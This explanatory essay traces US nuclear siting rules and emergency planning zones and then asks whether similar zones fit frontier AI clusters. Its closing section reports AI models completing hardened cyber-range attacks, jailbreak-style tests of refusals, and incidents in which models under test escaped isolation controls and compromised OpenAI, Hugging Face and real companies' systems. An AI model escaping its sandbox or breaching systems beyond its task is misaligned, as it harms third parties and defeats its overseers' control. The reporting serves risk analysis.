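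An applicant today follows the same sequence with newer estimates of what escapes from damaged fuel. The NRC staff's Regulatory Guide 4.7, *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024), describes current practice. The distances depend on the reactor's power, the permitted leak rate, the safety equipment and the local weather. Deep valleys, for example, can trap air and keep a plume concentrated.

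If the calculated dose at the boundary is too high, the applicant can add safety features instead of acquiring more land. A company that owns half a mile of land around its site, for example, can design the plant to meet the 25 rem limit at that distance. This is the trade between distance and safety features that McCullough described.

### People per square mile

The dose test does not limit how many people live beyond the low population zone in places too small or too scattered to count as a population center. For these places, Part 100 has only a general preference that reactors should be away from very densely populated centers, with low-density areas generally better. If a site is outside such a center but not in a low-density area, the NRC can still accept it for safety, environmental, economic or other reasons.

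The NRC staff's Regulatory Guide 4.7 recommends no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 20 miles from the reactor. That allows about 39,000 people within 5 miles and about 630,000 within 20. The limit applies when the NRC first approves the site and for about five years afterward. Workers and holidaymakers count in proportion to the time they spend in the area.

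About five million people were within 5 miles of Ravenswood during the day, or some 64,000 per square mile. Weighting commuters by the hours they spent there would lower that density, but even a tenth of it would be more than ten times the guideline.

The figure is guidance, and an applicant may justify another approach. For a site somewhat above 500, the applicant must look harder at less populated alternatives, but the denser site might still be chosen for its better road access or lower earthquake risk. The guideline does little to stop a suburb from growing toward a reactor after the plant is approved. Population growth alone gives the NRC no grounds for new restrictions and plays no part in license renewal, though the operator must update the emergency plan.

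The 20-mile distance is based on large water-cooled reactors. In February 2024 the NRC added an alternative for advanced designs, many of which are much smaller. The applicant calculates how far from the plant a person could receive 1 rem in the 30 days after an accident begins, and the limit of 500 people per square mile applies only within twice that distance. If the dose falls to 1 rem at 2 miles, the limit applies out to 4 miles. If the dose is already below 1 rem at the site boundary, the limit does not apply, and the plant could be built in a town of up to about 25,000 people.

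The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, called on the NRC in *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* to reconsider its population density criteria for advanced reactors. It argued that Congress had already directed the agency to modernize them.

### The changes of 2026

The NRC kept all three of the old distances when it wrote Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors of any technology, which it completed in early 2026. The section on *Population-related considerations* requires them for every site and again sets the dose limit at the exclusion boundary at 25 rem over any two hours. Another section, *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, makes the same limit a design requirement, so the applicant has to show that the plant's equipment and procedures keep the dose below it.

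The proposal of July 1, 2026 would go further, but mainly for small or low-risk plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two tiers of siting review. Tier 1 would apply revised, less detailed criteria to reactors whose accidents would have lower consequences, so a small reactor would need less investigation of its site. Tier 2 would keep all other reactors under the criteria that have applied since 1997, which the NRC thinks best suit large water-cooled plants.

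The proposed option of approving a site in a more densely populated area after weighing the risks and benefits to society may be a smaller change than it sounds, since the present rule already allows economic and other reasons to outweigh a preference for less populated land. Much would depend on how the NRC counts the benefits. Con Ed argued for Ravenswood largely by listing benefits to society, such as shorter power lines and cleaner air.

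The NRC also proposes to change the wording of the dose test by removing details about loss-of-coolant accidents and containment from the rule that sets out what a construction application must include. Designers of other kinds of reactor would still have to estimate a release, but they could calculate it from the physics of their own plant and rely on a "functional containment", a set of barriers that does the job of a single sealed building.

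Public comments were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he wanted the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### What an applicant has to know

Siting distances have changed by miles between 1950 and the proposals of 2026, but the method has changed much less. An applicant needs an upper estimate of how much radioactive material could escape. The "maximum credible accident" is a judgment about which failures are believable, and the people who devised it knew that worse ones could happen. The release also has a physical limit, because even with its containment gone, a reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it holds. Engineers can calculate that quantity fairly closely from the reactor's power and operating history.

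The applicant must also know where the release will start, because every distance in Part 100 is measured from the reactor. For sites with several reactors, the older section has two rules. If an accident in one reactor could not set off an accident in another, the applicant draws the boundaries around each and uses their combined outline. If the reactors are connected closely enough for an accident to spread, the applicant generally has to assume that they all release their material at once. In both cases, the release starts from buildings at known positions on one site.

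Finally, the rules work only if the dose is low enough at some distance from the reactor. For Con Ed's plant that distance would have been more than 13 miles, beyond most of New York City, and for some advanced reactors it may be no farther than the fence. The rules can be used to draw a boundary in either case, but not for a hazard that is as great a hundred miles away as it is next door, however dangerous it is.

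## Emergency planning zones around reactors

Siting rules limit how many people live near a reactor when the NRC first approves the site, while emergency plans cover whoever is there during an accident. Until the late 1970s, the NRC required little planning outside the plant site. According to Senate testimony by Donna Hastie, a license required off-site plans only for the low population zone, within about 3 miles of the plant, and only the plant's own plan had to be submitted.

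State radiation officials asked the NRC which accident they should prepare for. An NRC and EPA task force took up the question in 1976 and decided not to pick one. Its 1978 report, NUREG-0396, examined a range of accidents to determine how far from the plant each would justify protecting people. The distances were about 10 miles for exposure to the radioactive plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water.

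### How the task force reached 10 and 50 miles

Its standard was the protective action guide, the projected dose at which officials should consider telling people to shelter or leave. The guides at the time were 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. A projected dose is what a person would receive without sheltering or leaving, so officials can compare it with the guide before anyone has received it.

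The task force began with design-basis accidents, the ones a plant must be built to withstand. It took the dose calculations that utilities had already filed for a major loss of coolant and extended them to greater distances. The dose did not exceed the upper guides beyond 10 miles at any site. Under the stricter lower guides, more than 70% of plants needed no action beyond that distance.

For core melts, the task force relied on the 1975 federal study of reactor accidents, which put the chance of a melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If a melt happened, the chance of exceeding the guide doses was about 70% at 2 miles, 40% at 5 miles and 30% at 10 miles. So the chance that an accident would call for protective action 10 miles from a reactor was roughly 1.5 in 100,000 per year. For the worst melts, the task force instead asked whether the dose could quickly kill or seriously injure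 people. The chance of such doses dropped steeply at around 10 miles.

Another argument was that officials who had planned sirens, roads and shelters for 10 miles could extend the response to 15 or 20 miles if they had to, which would be much easier than starting from nothing.

The choice of 10 miles, rather than 8 or 15, is a judgment about how much risk to plan for in detail and does not follow from those percentages alone. The task force accepted a 30% chance of exceeding the guides, which is not small, because melts themselves seemed so unlikely.

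The 50-mile zone is meant to protect people from contaminated food and water, especially milk. The task force chose 50 miles partly because the wind would probably shift before a plume travelled that far and many of the particles would have settled by then. It also wanted the two zones to be consistent, and judged that the chance of exceeding the food guides at 50 miles was similar to the chance of exceeding the plume guides at 10. Nobody plans to evacuate the larger zone. Farmers there would put cows on stored feed while inspectors tested the milk, and there would usually be days to take these steps.

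### Three Mile Island and the 1980 rule

The report was still only advice on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Two days later, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem per hour directly above a vent at the plant. NRC staff in Washington had just calculated the same dose rate for the ground outside the fence, and some of them took the reading as confirmation. They recommended evacuating people for miles downwind. Governor Dick Thornburgh first told everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors. After more calls, he advised pregnant women and small children within 5 miles to leave.

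That advice applied to a few thousand people, but an NRC survey later estimated that about 144,000 left. Local officials who had plans for a 5-mile radius spent the weekend trying to write plans for 10 miles and then 20. The average dose to people in the surrounding region was about a thousandth of a rem, so the containment had worked. Almost nobody could be sure of that at the time.

The commission endorsed the two zones that October and wrote them into law in August 1980. In the preamble to the rule, the NRC explained that the accident had shown that siting and engineering needed to be backed up by the ability to protect people during an accident. Events inside a plant could also set off a response outside it even if little radiation escaped.

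Under the 1980 rule, a new plant could not get an operating license unless the NRC found "reasonable assurance" that the operator and the state and local governments could protect the public. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judged the state and local plans, and the NRC judged the operator's and made the overall decision. The rule also covered plants already running. If the NRC found serious deficiencies and nobody corrected them within four months, it had to decide whether to shut the reactor down.

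Some commenters asked the NRC to make 10 miles a maximum and to delete references to NUREG-0396 so that opponents could not argue about its meaning in hearings. The commission instead kept the distance at "about" 10 miles and let local planners decide the exact shape. It also allowed smaller zones for reactors below 250 thermal megawatts and for Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, because these reactors held less radioactive material and would generally release it more slowly. Federal guidance set their zones at about 5 miles. The current requirements, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, leave the zone size for research reactors to case-by-case decisions.

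### What happens inside a zone

The operator sorts every emergency into one of four classes.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Radiation expected beyond the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be weakening, or there is a security threat | None that needs a response |
| Alert | Safety has, or may have, weakened substantially | At most a small fraction of the guide doses |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below the guide doses outside the site |
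| General emergency | Severe core damage with possible loss of containment, or attackers in control of the plant | Above the guide doses outside the site |

The last column matters most for the public. A general emergency is one in which the operator can reasonably expect off-site doses to exceed EPA's guides, according to a 2025 NRC notice reposted by FR Tracker. EPA's guide for sheltering or evacuation is still 1 to 5 rem, now counted over four days.

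The operator has 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the evidence is available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The authorities must then be able to alert essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes. If they decide at once to alert the public, people may hear a siren 45 minutes after the control room gets the first clear sign of trouble. In the fastest accidents the task force had considered, the release starts after 30 minutes, so even this schedule could be too slow for people next to the plant.

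Several commenters in 1980 objected that the last of these limits had no scientific basis and ignored the difference between people a mile away and people nine miles away. The NRC admitted that the technical basis was disputed and the cost might be high. It answered that it had to draw a line somewhere and that warning people street by street would take several hours. It also noted that some accidents would leave officials plenty of time to decide whether to sound the sirens.

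A siren does not mean "leave". It tells people to turn on a radio or television and find out what to do, and in many places phone alerts now do part of the same job. Officials then choose among a few actions:

- **Sheltering.** People go indoors, close the windows and turn off ventilation. A wooden house blocks only about a tenth of the gamma radiation from a passing plume, while a large office building can block four-fifths or more.
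- **Evacuation.** Officials usually start with everyone within 2 miles and people up to 5 miles downwind, a shape that planners call a keyhole. They extend it if the wind turns or the plant gets worse.
- **Potassium iodide.** The tablets fill the thyroid with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. They work best if people take them before or soon after exposure, and they do nothing for any other organ or against any other substance.

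The choice between evacuating and sheltering depends on timing. A bus that leaves four hours before the plume arrives gets its passengers out with no dose, but if it is caught in traffic under the plume, it protects them less than a brick building would. The operator therefore has to estimate how long it would take to evacuate different parts of the zone in good and bad weather.

The 1980 rule required each operator to hold an exercise with local governments every year, and a larger one with federal agencies every five years. The main off-site exercise now generally takes place every two years. FEMA staff check whether a county can staff its emergency center, run its reception centers and issue a message that matches the operator's advice. Because the public does not have to take part, an exercise tests officials better than it tests evacuation traffic.

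### Shoreham

Local governments would have to close the roads, drive the buses and open the shelters, and the NRC had no power to make them do it. Commenters warned in 1980 that the rule would give local governments a veto over nuclear plants. The NRC acknowledged that a government could stop a plant through inaction, but it expected local officials to act as partners. It thought the power to stop a plant this way was not very different from existing powers over zoning or electricity rates, although those generally involved a single decision and emergency plans needed continuing cooperation.

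In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, New York, refused to adopt an emergency plan for the Shoreham reactor, concluding that no plan could protect the population. The Long Island Lighting Company was finishing the reactor on the north shore of Long Island, some 60 miles east of Manhattan. Long Island is narrow and its bridges to the mainland are at the western end, so many people east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to escape. The county also worried that far more people would evacuate than officials had told to go, as had happened at Three Mile Island. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county's refusal.

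Shoreham's owner wrote its own emergency plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. In 1985 a state court held that a private company could not take over such police powers. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let an operator submit a plan without the local governments' participation. It assumed that officials would do their best in a real emergency and would probably follow the operator's plan. The NRC gave Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989.

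By then the company had already agreed to give up the plant. Under a settlement with the state, it sold Shoreham for one dollar to a public authority, which dismantled it. Customers paid higher electricity rates to cover much of the cost. The reactor had cost more than $5 billion and had never run above 5% of full power.

The county's refusal delayed the Shoreham plant for years, at great expense, and helped make it politically hopeless, even though the NRC eventually found a way to grant the license. People who live inside a planning zone have a claim to be consulted that people outside it lack, and at Shoreham that claim influenced the outcome.

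### Evidence from evacuations and Fukushima

No American plant has declared a general emergency under the four-class system, so the best domestic evidence about evacuation comes from floods, fires and chemical spills. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories identified 230 evacuations of at least 1,000 people between 1990 and 2003 and studied 50 of them for the NRC. Nearly all went well, including many that officials improvised. In most cases, people leaving from outside the affected area did not seriously slow traffic. The evidence is encouraging, but few of those evacuations involved a hazard that people fear as much as radiation, or as many people as live around some reactors.

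After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactors melted down. The authorities expanded the evacuation zone in steps, from 2 kilometers around the plant that evening to 3, then to 10 before dawn and 20 (about 12 miles) by the next night. On March 15 they told people between 20 and 30 kilometers away to stay indoors. Many ran short of food and medicine because delivery drivers would not come, and ten days later the government encouraged people in that area to leave too.

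Those circles did not match the contamination. Rain and snow deposited heavy contamination to the northwest, including on the village of Iitate, much of which lies more than 30 kilometers from the plant. The government did not order its residents to leave until late April. By then, officials had evacuated places within the 20-kilometer circle that turned out to be much less contaminated.

On March 16 the US government advised its citizens in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, about four times Japan's evacuation distance. NRC staff had little information about conditions there, so they ran a computer model with pessimistic assumptions about the damage to the fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fact Sheet Emergency Planning* (2019) argued from this advice that an American accident could also require evacuation beyond 10 miles, and that the NRC should base larger zones on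 a scientific assessment of each site. The advice was inconsistent with US rules, which do not require any plant to plan for evacuation out to 50 miles. But the advice was a precaution, and the doses people received do not support evacuating that far in every direction.

The Fukushima evacuation also caused deaths. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the move, from causes such as hypothermia and dehydration. Some had spent hours on buses without medical staff. In a 2013 study of five nursing homes, Nomura and colleagues found that the death rate among residents in the year after the disaster was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rate differed a lot between homes, and Nomura and colleagues attributed this partly to how carefully each home had organized the move and the care that followed.

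Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, which include deaths from stress, interrupted treatment and suicide but not from drowning or collapsed buildings. The nuclear evacuation did not cause all of them, because the tsunami also left many people homeless. But neighboring Miyagi, which lost several times as many people to the tsunami, certified fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths. The most obvious reason for the difference is the long nuclear displacement in Fukushima.

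The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that evacuation spared adults up to about 50 millisieverts (5 rem). At a risk of 5% per sievert, that is a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding a fatal cancer, probably decades later. That benefit may justify a bus ride for a healthy child, but it almost certainly did not justify evacuating a bedridden 90-year-old without an ambulance and somewhere warm to go.

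In 2025 the NRC agreed to consider a petitioner's request for a rule requiring protective actions to do more good than harm. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* summarizes the petitioner's estimates, in which displacement causes 12 times as many deaths among the public as radiation in one scenario and up to 600 times as many in others. Such a wide range mostly reflects the assumptions behind the estimates. The NRC did accept that studies link prolonged displacement to extra deaths among vulnerable people.

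### Simulated accidents at two American plants

The NRC's main modern test of the old assumptions is *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012), or SOARCA. It examined two plants of different types, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The analysts selected severe accidents they judged likely enough to matter, mostly ones in which an earthquake cuts off all electrical power. One computer model simulated the fuel overheating and the containment leaking or breaking. A second simulated how the release would spread over the actual population around each site, using local weather and evacuation times. The analysts ran each accident twice, once with the emergency equipment that plants had added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and once assuming it failed.

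With the equipment working, operators either prevented the melt or delayed and reduced the release. Without it, the accidents still developed more slowly than older studies had assumed. A 1982 siting study's worst case had two-thirds of the core's cesium escaping, starting after an hour and a half. In SOARCA's long blackouts, the release began after about 20 hours at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry, and no more than a few percent of the cesium escaped. One modeled accident at Surry, with a ruptured steam generator tube, began releasing material after only three and a half hours. The calculated risk of early death from radiation was essentially zero in every case.

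For the long blackout at Peach Bottom, the figures were:

- The accident has a chance of about 3 in a million per year.
- If it happens and nobody stops it, the average person within 10 miles has an extra chance of about 9 in 100,000 of dying from cancer, under the linear no-threshold model.
- Multiplying the two gives about 3 in 10 billion per year. The NRC's safety goal for cancer deaths near a plant is 2 in a million per year, several thousand times higher.

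SOARCA is good evidence that reactor accidents tend to leave time to act, but weaker evidence that a 10-mile zone is the right size, because the model assumed 99.5% of people within 10 miles would evacuate. Most of the remaining cancer risk came from people later returning to lightly contaminated homes, and that risk depends on cleanup standards and very little on emergency warnings. The study also left out the pools of used fuel and covered only one reactor at a time, whereas three cores melted at the Fukushima site.

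In February 2012 a group of environmental and civic organizations petitioned the NRC to enlarge the plume zone to 25 miles. In the petition, posted by BREDL (2012), an environmental group in the American South, they argued that experience showed that SOARCA and the NRC's fuel pool studies seriously underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. The NRC refused the request in 2014, maintaining that the existing zones were adequate and that officials could extend protective actions beyond them if necessary. At Fukushima, the Japanese authorities did extend the evacuation far beyond the area they had prepared, which supports the NRC's claim that this can be done. But the improvised part of the evacuation went badly, which supports the petitioners' case for planning over a larger area.

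### Sizing a zone by dose

By this time companies were designing reactors much smaller than those the task force had in mind. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative for them, because the existing requirements focused on large water-cooled plants. The rule is section 50.160 of the federal nuclear regulations, and a companion section contains the test for the plume zone. The zone is the area where two things are true:

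- A member of the public could receive more than 1 rem over the 96 hours after a release begins, taking into account the likelihood of accidents, the source term, the timing and the weather.
- People would need prompt protective measures that officials have worked out in advance.

One rem over 96 hours is the lower end of EPA's guide for evacuation, which measures dose over four days. The new rule thus has the applicant apply the task force's reasoning to derive a distance for its own reactor, instead of using the distance the task force derived for large reactors.

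The worked example used earlier assumed a dose of 25 rem half a mile from the reactor, falling as distance to the power 1.5. Suppose that people would receive this whole dose within the 96 hours, and that the accident is likely enough to count. The edge of the zone is then the distance r, in miles, at which

25 × (0.5/r)^1.5 = 1

which gives r = 0.5 × 25^(2/3), or about 4.3 miles. Because the dose is proportional to the release, the same formula gives the edge for larger and smaller accidents.

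| Size of release | Dose at half a mile | Distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 250 rem | 20 miles |
| 3.6 times as large | 89 rem | 10 miles |
| As in the example | 25 rem | 4.3 miles |
| One-tenth | 2.5 rem | 0.9 miles |
| One twenty-fifth | 1 rem | 0.5 miles |
| One-hundredth | 0.25 rem | 0.2 miles |

If the plant's fence is half a mile from the reactor, a release one twenty-fifth as large puts the edge of the zone exactly at the fence. With a release one-hundredth as large, the dose outside never reaches 1 rem, and there is nobody off the site for whom to plan an evacuation under this rule. (Like the earlier figures, these are only illustrative.)

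NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, had already proposed a similar method. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards backed it in October 2022. According to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*, the zone for a planned NuScale plant could have ended at the site boundary. The developers cancelled the project a year later because it had become too expensive, so the zone never took effect.

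When the NRC first proposed its own rule, Utility Dive reported that critics, including some regulators, worried that smaller zones would be dangerous. Part of their concern is that applicants calculate the size of their own zones. An applicant can shrink its zone by making large releases physically impossible, for instance by putting less fuel in the reactor. It can also shrink the zone without changing the reactor, by arguing that large releases are too unlikely to count, but a novel reactor has little operating history against which to check that claim. The NRC's guidance for the rule, Regulatory Guide 1.242, helps applicants meet the requirements but cannot make up for the lack of operating history.

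Even if a reactor's plume zone ends at the site boundary, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* requires the operator to classify emergencies, assess releases, protect workers, recommend actions to outside authorities and show in drills that its staff can do all this. The operator must also be able to help keep contaminated food and water from reaching people. Evacuation estimates, public alerts and exercises with outside organizations are required only if the zone extends beyond the site boundary.

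Emergency planning zones are meant to cover the area where the projected radiation dose would justify acting quickly. For large reactors, estimates made in the 1970s put that distance at 10 miles. Those estimates concerned radioactive materials such as iodine and cesium, so they give no reason to draw a 10-mile zone around a data center.

### The proposal of July 2026

The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would open the method in Section 50.160 to all applicants and existing licensees, Power Magazine reported, so the operator of a large plant with a 10-mile zone could choose to calculate its own. The agency would still require reasonable assurance that officials can protect the public, but would remove detailed instructions that it considers less important to safety. Operators would also get more freedom over public alert systems,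 changes to their emergency plans and exercises held before a plant opens.

The proposal includes the principle that planned protective actions should produce "more benefit than harm", roughly what the petitioner had asked for. Applied carefully, it could mean keeping nursing home residents indoors until ambulances arrive, while their neighbors leave. It could also be used to argue for smaller zones in general, which would be a mistake if the harm comes from bad preparation. The Japanese nursing homes that organized their evacuations well lost fewer residents, and a smaller zone would leave fewer nursing homes with a plan.

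As of September 1, 2026, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on February 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If the NRC adopts the rule in this form, much of the argument over a large plant's zone will be about which accidents to include in the calculation. In the worked example, an operator who persuaded the NRC to exclude every release larger than a tenth of the original would move the edge of the zone from 4.3 miles to 0.9 miles without changing the reactor.

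## How harm from a frontier AI cluster reaches people

Whether the edge of an emergency planning zone is 4.3 miles from a reactor or 0.9, it separates people who may have to move quickly from people who probably will not. A boundary of this kind is useful only under four conditions:

1. The hazard starts at a known place, which gives officials a point to measure from.
2. Whatever carries the hazard thins it out on the way.
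3. The hazard travels slowly enough for people to act before it arrives.
4. Moving away protects them.

A reactor accident meets all four conditions, though imperfectly. The fuel is in one building, the wind dilutes the plume, a slow plume takes hours to travel ten miles, and people who leave its path stop inhaling it. The siting rules and emergency plans depend on each of these conditions, though no regulation lists them together.

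Plans for some other hazards, such as dam failures, also depend on how the harm spreads. Water from a failed dam starts at a known place, takes time to reach each town downstream, and doesn't reach people who get to high ground. Planners map the valley that the flood would fill instead of drawing a circle around the dam. A protective zone can have almost any shape, as long as people outside it are safer than people inside.

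A frontier cluster could contribute to serious harm in at least three ways. A customer could misuse a model over the internet, a thief could copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, or a model could act harmfully on its own over networks.

| Event | Where the harm starts | What carries it | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | The damaged core | Wind, then food and water | Mostly people near the plant and downwind |
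| Customer misuses a model | With the customer, using a model in one or more data centers | The internet or, for a disease, infected people | Organizations with weak defenses, or people without immunity |
| Thief runs stolen weights | On whatever machines the thief uses | The same | The same |
| Model acts harmfully by itself | On the developer's systems, at least at first | Network connections | Organizations with poorly protected systems that the model can reach |

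### Customers who misuse a model

Suppose a criminal in one country pays for access to a model running in a data center in another, and uses it to break into the computers of a hospital in a third. The data center may change from one hour to the next, since companies run the same model in several countries at once. Emergency planning zones around all of those data centers might not include the hospital.

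Distance also dilutes a plume carried by the wind, but it doesn't degrade a file sent over the internet. Equipment along the cable restores the signal, and the computers at each end check for errors and resend missing data, so a file that arrives 5,000 miles away is identical to the original. Light in a glass fiber covers that distance in about 0.04 seconds. In that time, a plume in a 2-mile-per-hour wind would move a little over an inch.

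The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best current evidence of what a model could do to a distant network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

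Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models, each of which had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

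| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI also thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

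*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect public use, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The machines had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

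The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. Old equipment would probably make a real network easier to attack, while an alert security team would make it harder. AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. The results are strong evidence that a model can break into a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence about whether it could break into a bank with security staff on duty all night.

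These results don't depend on the distance between the model and its target. The $168 was the cost of computing. Moving the target 5,000 miles farther away would add a fraction of a second to each exchange and almost nothing to that cost.

The attacks took time, and fifteen hours is within the range of warning times that the NRC and EPA assumed for reactor accidents, so a cyberattack can be slow enough for people to respond. But the target's own staff or security provider have to respond, and they can disconnect a machine or lock an account.

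In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published lessons from simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure operators. CISA's testers gained extensive control at both, but only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). The agency attributed the difference to security problems (Geller, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, 2026). Two organizations are a tiny sample, but they show that the same kind of attack can have different results at different targets.

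The time available may also be shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

Whether real attacks succeed also seems to depend on the target's defenses. In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such attack reportedly compromised the European Commission in October. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent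 nearly everything it had seen.

The rise is recent, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) does not quantify it. The article reports that at the start of November, officials could point to a surge in the flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably not change what attackers want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate at larger scale. That would put neglected systems at greater risk wherever they are. On December 1, the day AISI published its results, NCSC addressed the warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* to "all organisations", whereas a nuclear siren is meant for people within about ten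 miles.

A developer can also train its model to refuse harmful requests. In tests that used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, so refusals reduce misuse but don't end it. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Refusals apply wherever the customer lives.

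Harm from biological misuse would spread differently. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says governments are concerned that future models could make it easier for malicious people to create cyberweapons and even biological weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) agrees that such risks should be taken seriously, but says it is uncertain whether they are real or hypothetical. Evidence is harder to get than for hacking, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated company but cannot run an experiment to test whether it helps someone start an epidemic.

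If a customer did succeed, the outbreak would start wherever that person released the pathogen, and infected people would carry it from there. Unlike a radioactive plume, which dilutes as it travels, an outbreak can grow as it spreads. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. Contact, immunity and medical care would largely determine who became seriously ill. Keeping people away from the infected would help, but a quarantine zone would be centered on the patients, who might be on a different continent from the data center that ran the model.

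### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. AI Frontiers contrasts nuclear technology, which depends on scarce materials from a limited number of places, with technical knowledge, which people can copy and share indefinitely. Belfield, who is much more favorable to nuclear comparisons, also cites theft by malicious actors as a reason to regulate a model before its release.

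Harm from a stolen model begins after it has been copied, on whatever machines the thief uses to run it. Shutting down the original cluster would not stop the copy from running. There could be copies in ten countries, and a regulator might not know about any of them.

Engineers can put an upper bound on a reactor accident because a reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it holds. Theft of a model also has no equivalent limit, since the thief can make as many copies of the file as there is storage for. Running the copies is harder because a large model needs many chips, so the harm would depend partly on how much computing power the thief could get, and hardly at all on the size of the cluster that trained the model.

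A developer's safeguards work best while the developer is running the model. It can then watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can do neither when someone runs a stolen copy. AISI's tests with safeguards off may therefore better indicate what a capable thief could do than what an ordinary customer could. A thief might still lack the hardware or skill to run the model as well as its developer does.

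Attackers already use open models. The developers published the weights deliberately, and no one can recall them. The NCSC attributes the drop in attackers' costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attacks using open models provide some evidence of how copied weights cause harm. They are less useful for estimating how much harm stolen weights would cause, since a thief would presumably take a model that was better than the free ones.

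The victims could be anywhere. People near the cluster that lost the weights would be at no greater risk than anyone else with the same defenses.

### Models that act harmfully over networks

A model can also cause harm that neither its developer nor a customer intended. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities, the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

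Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*). Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. In most of the summer's cases, the models used basic methods to get in.

All of this happened in security tests, and OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would attack someone during ordinary work, but they are better evidence of how the harm would spread. It started on the developer's systems and spread over a network to organizations whose systems the models could get into, so moving Hugging Face's staff to another city would not have protected the company.

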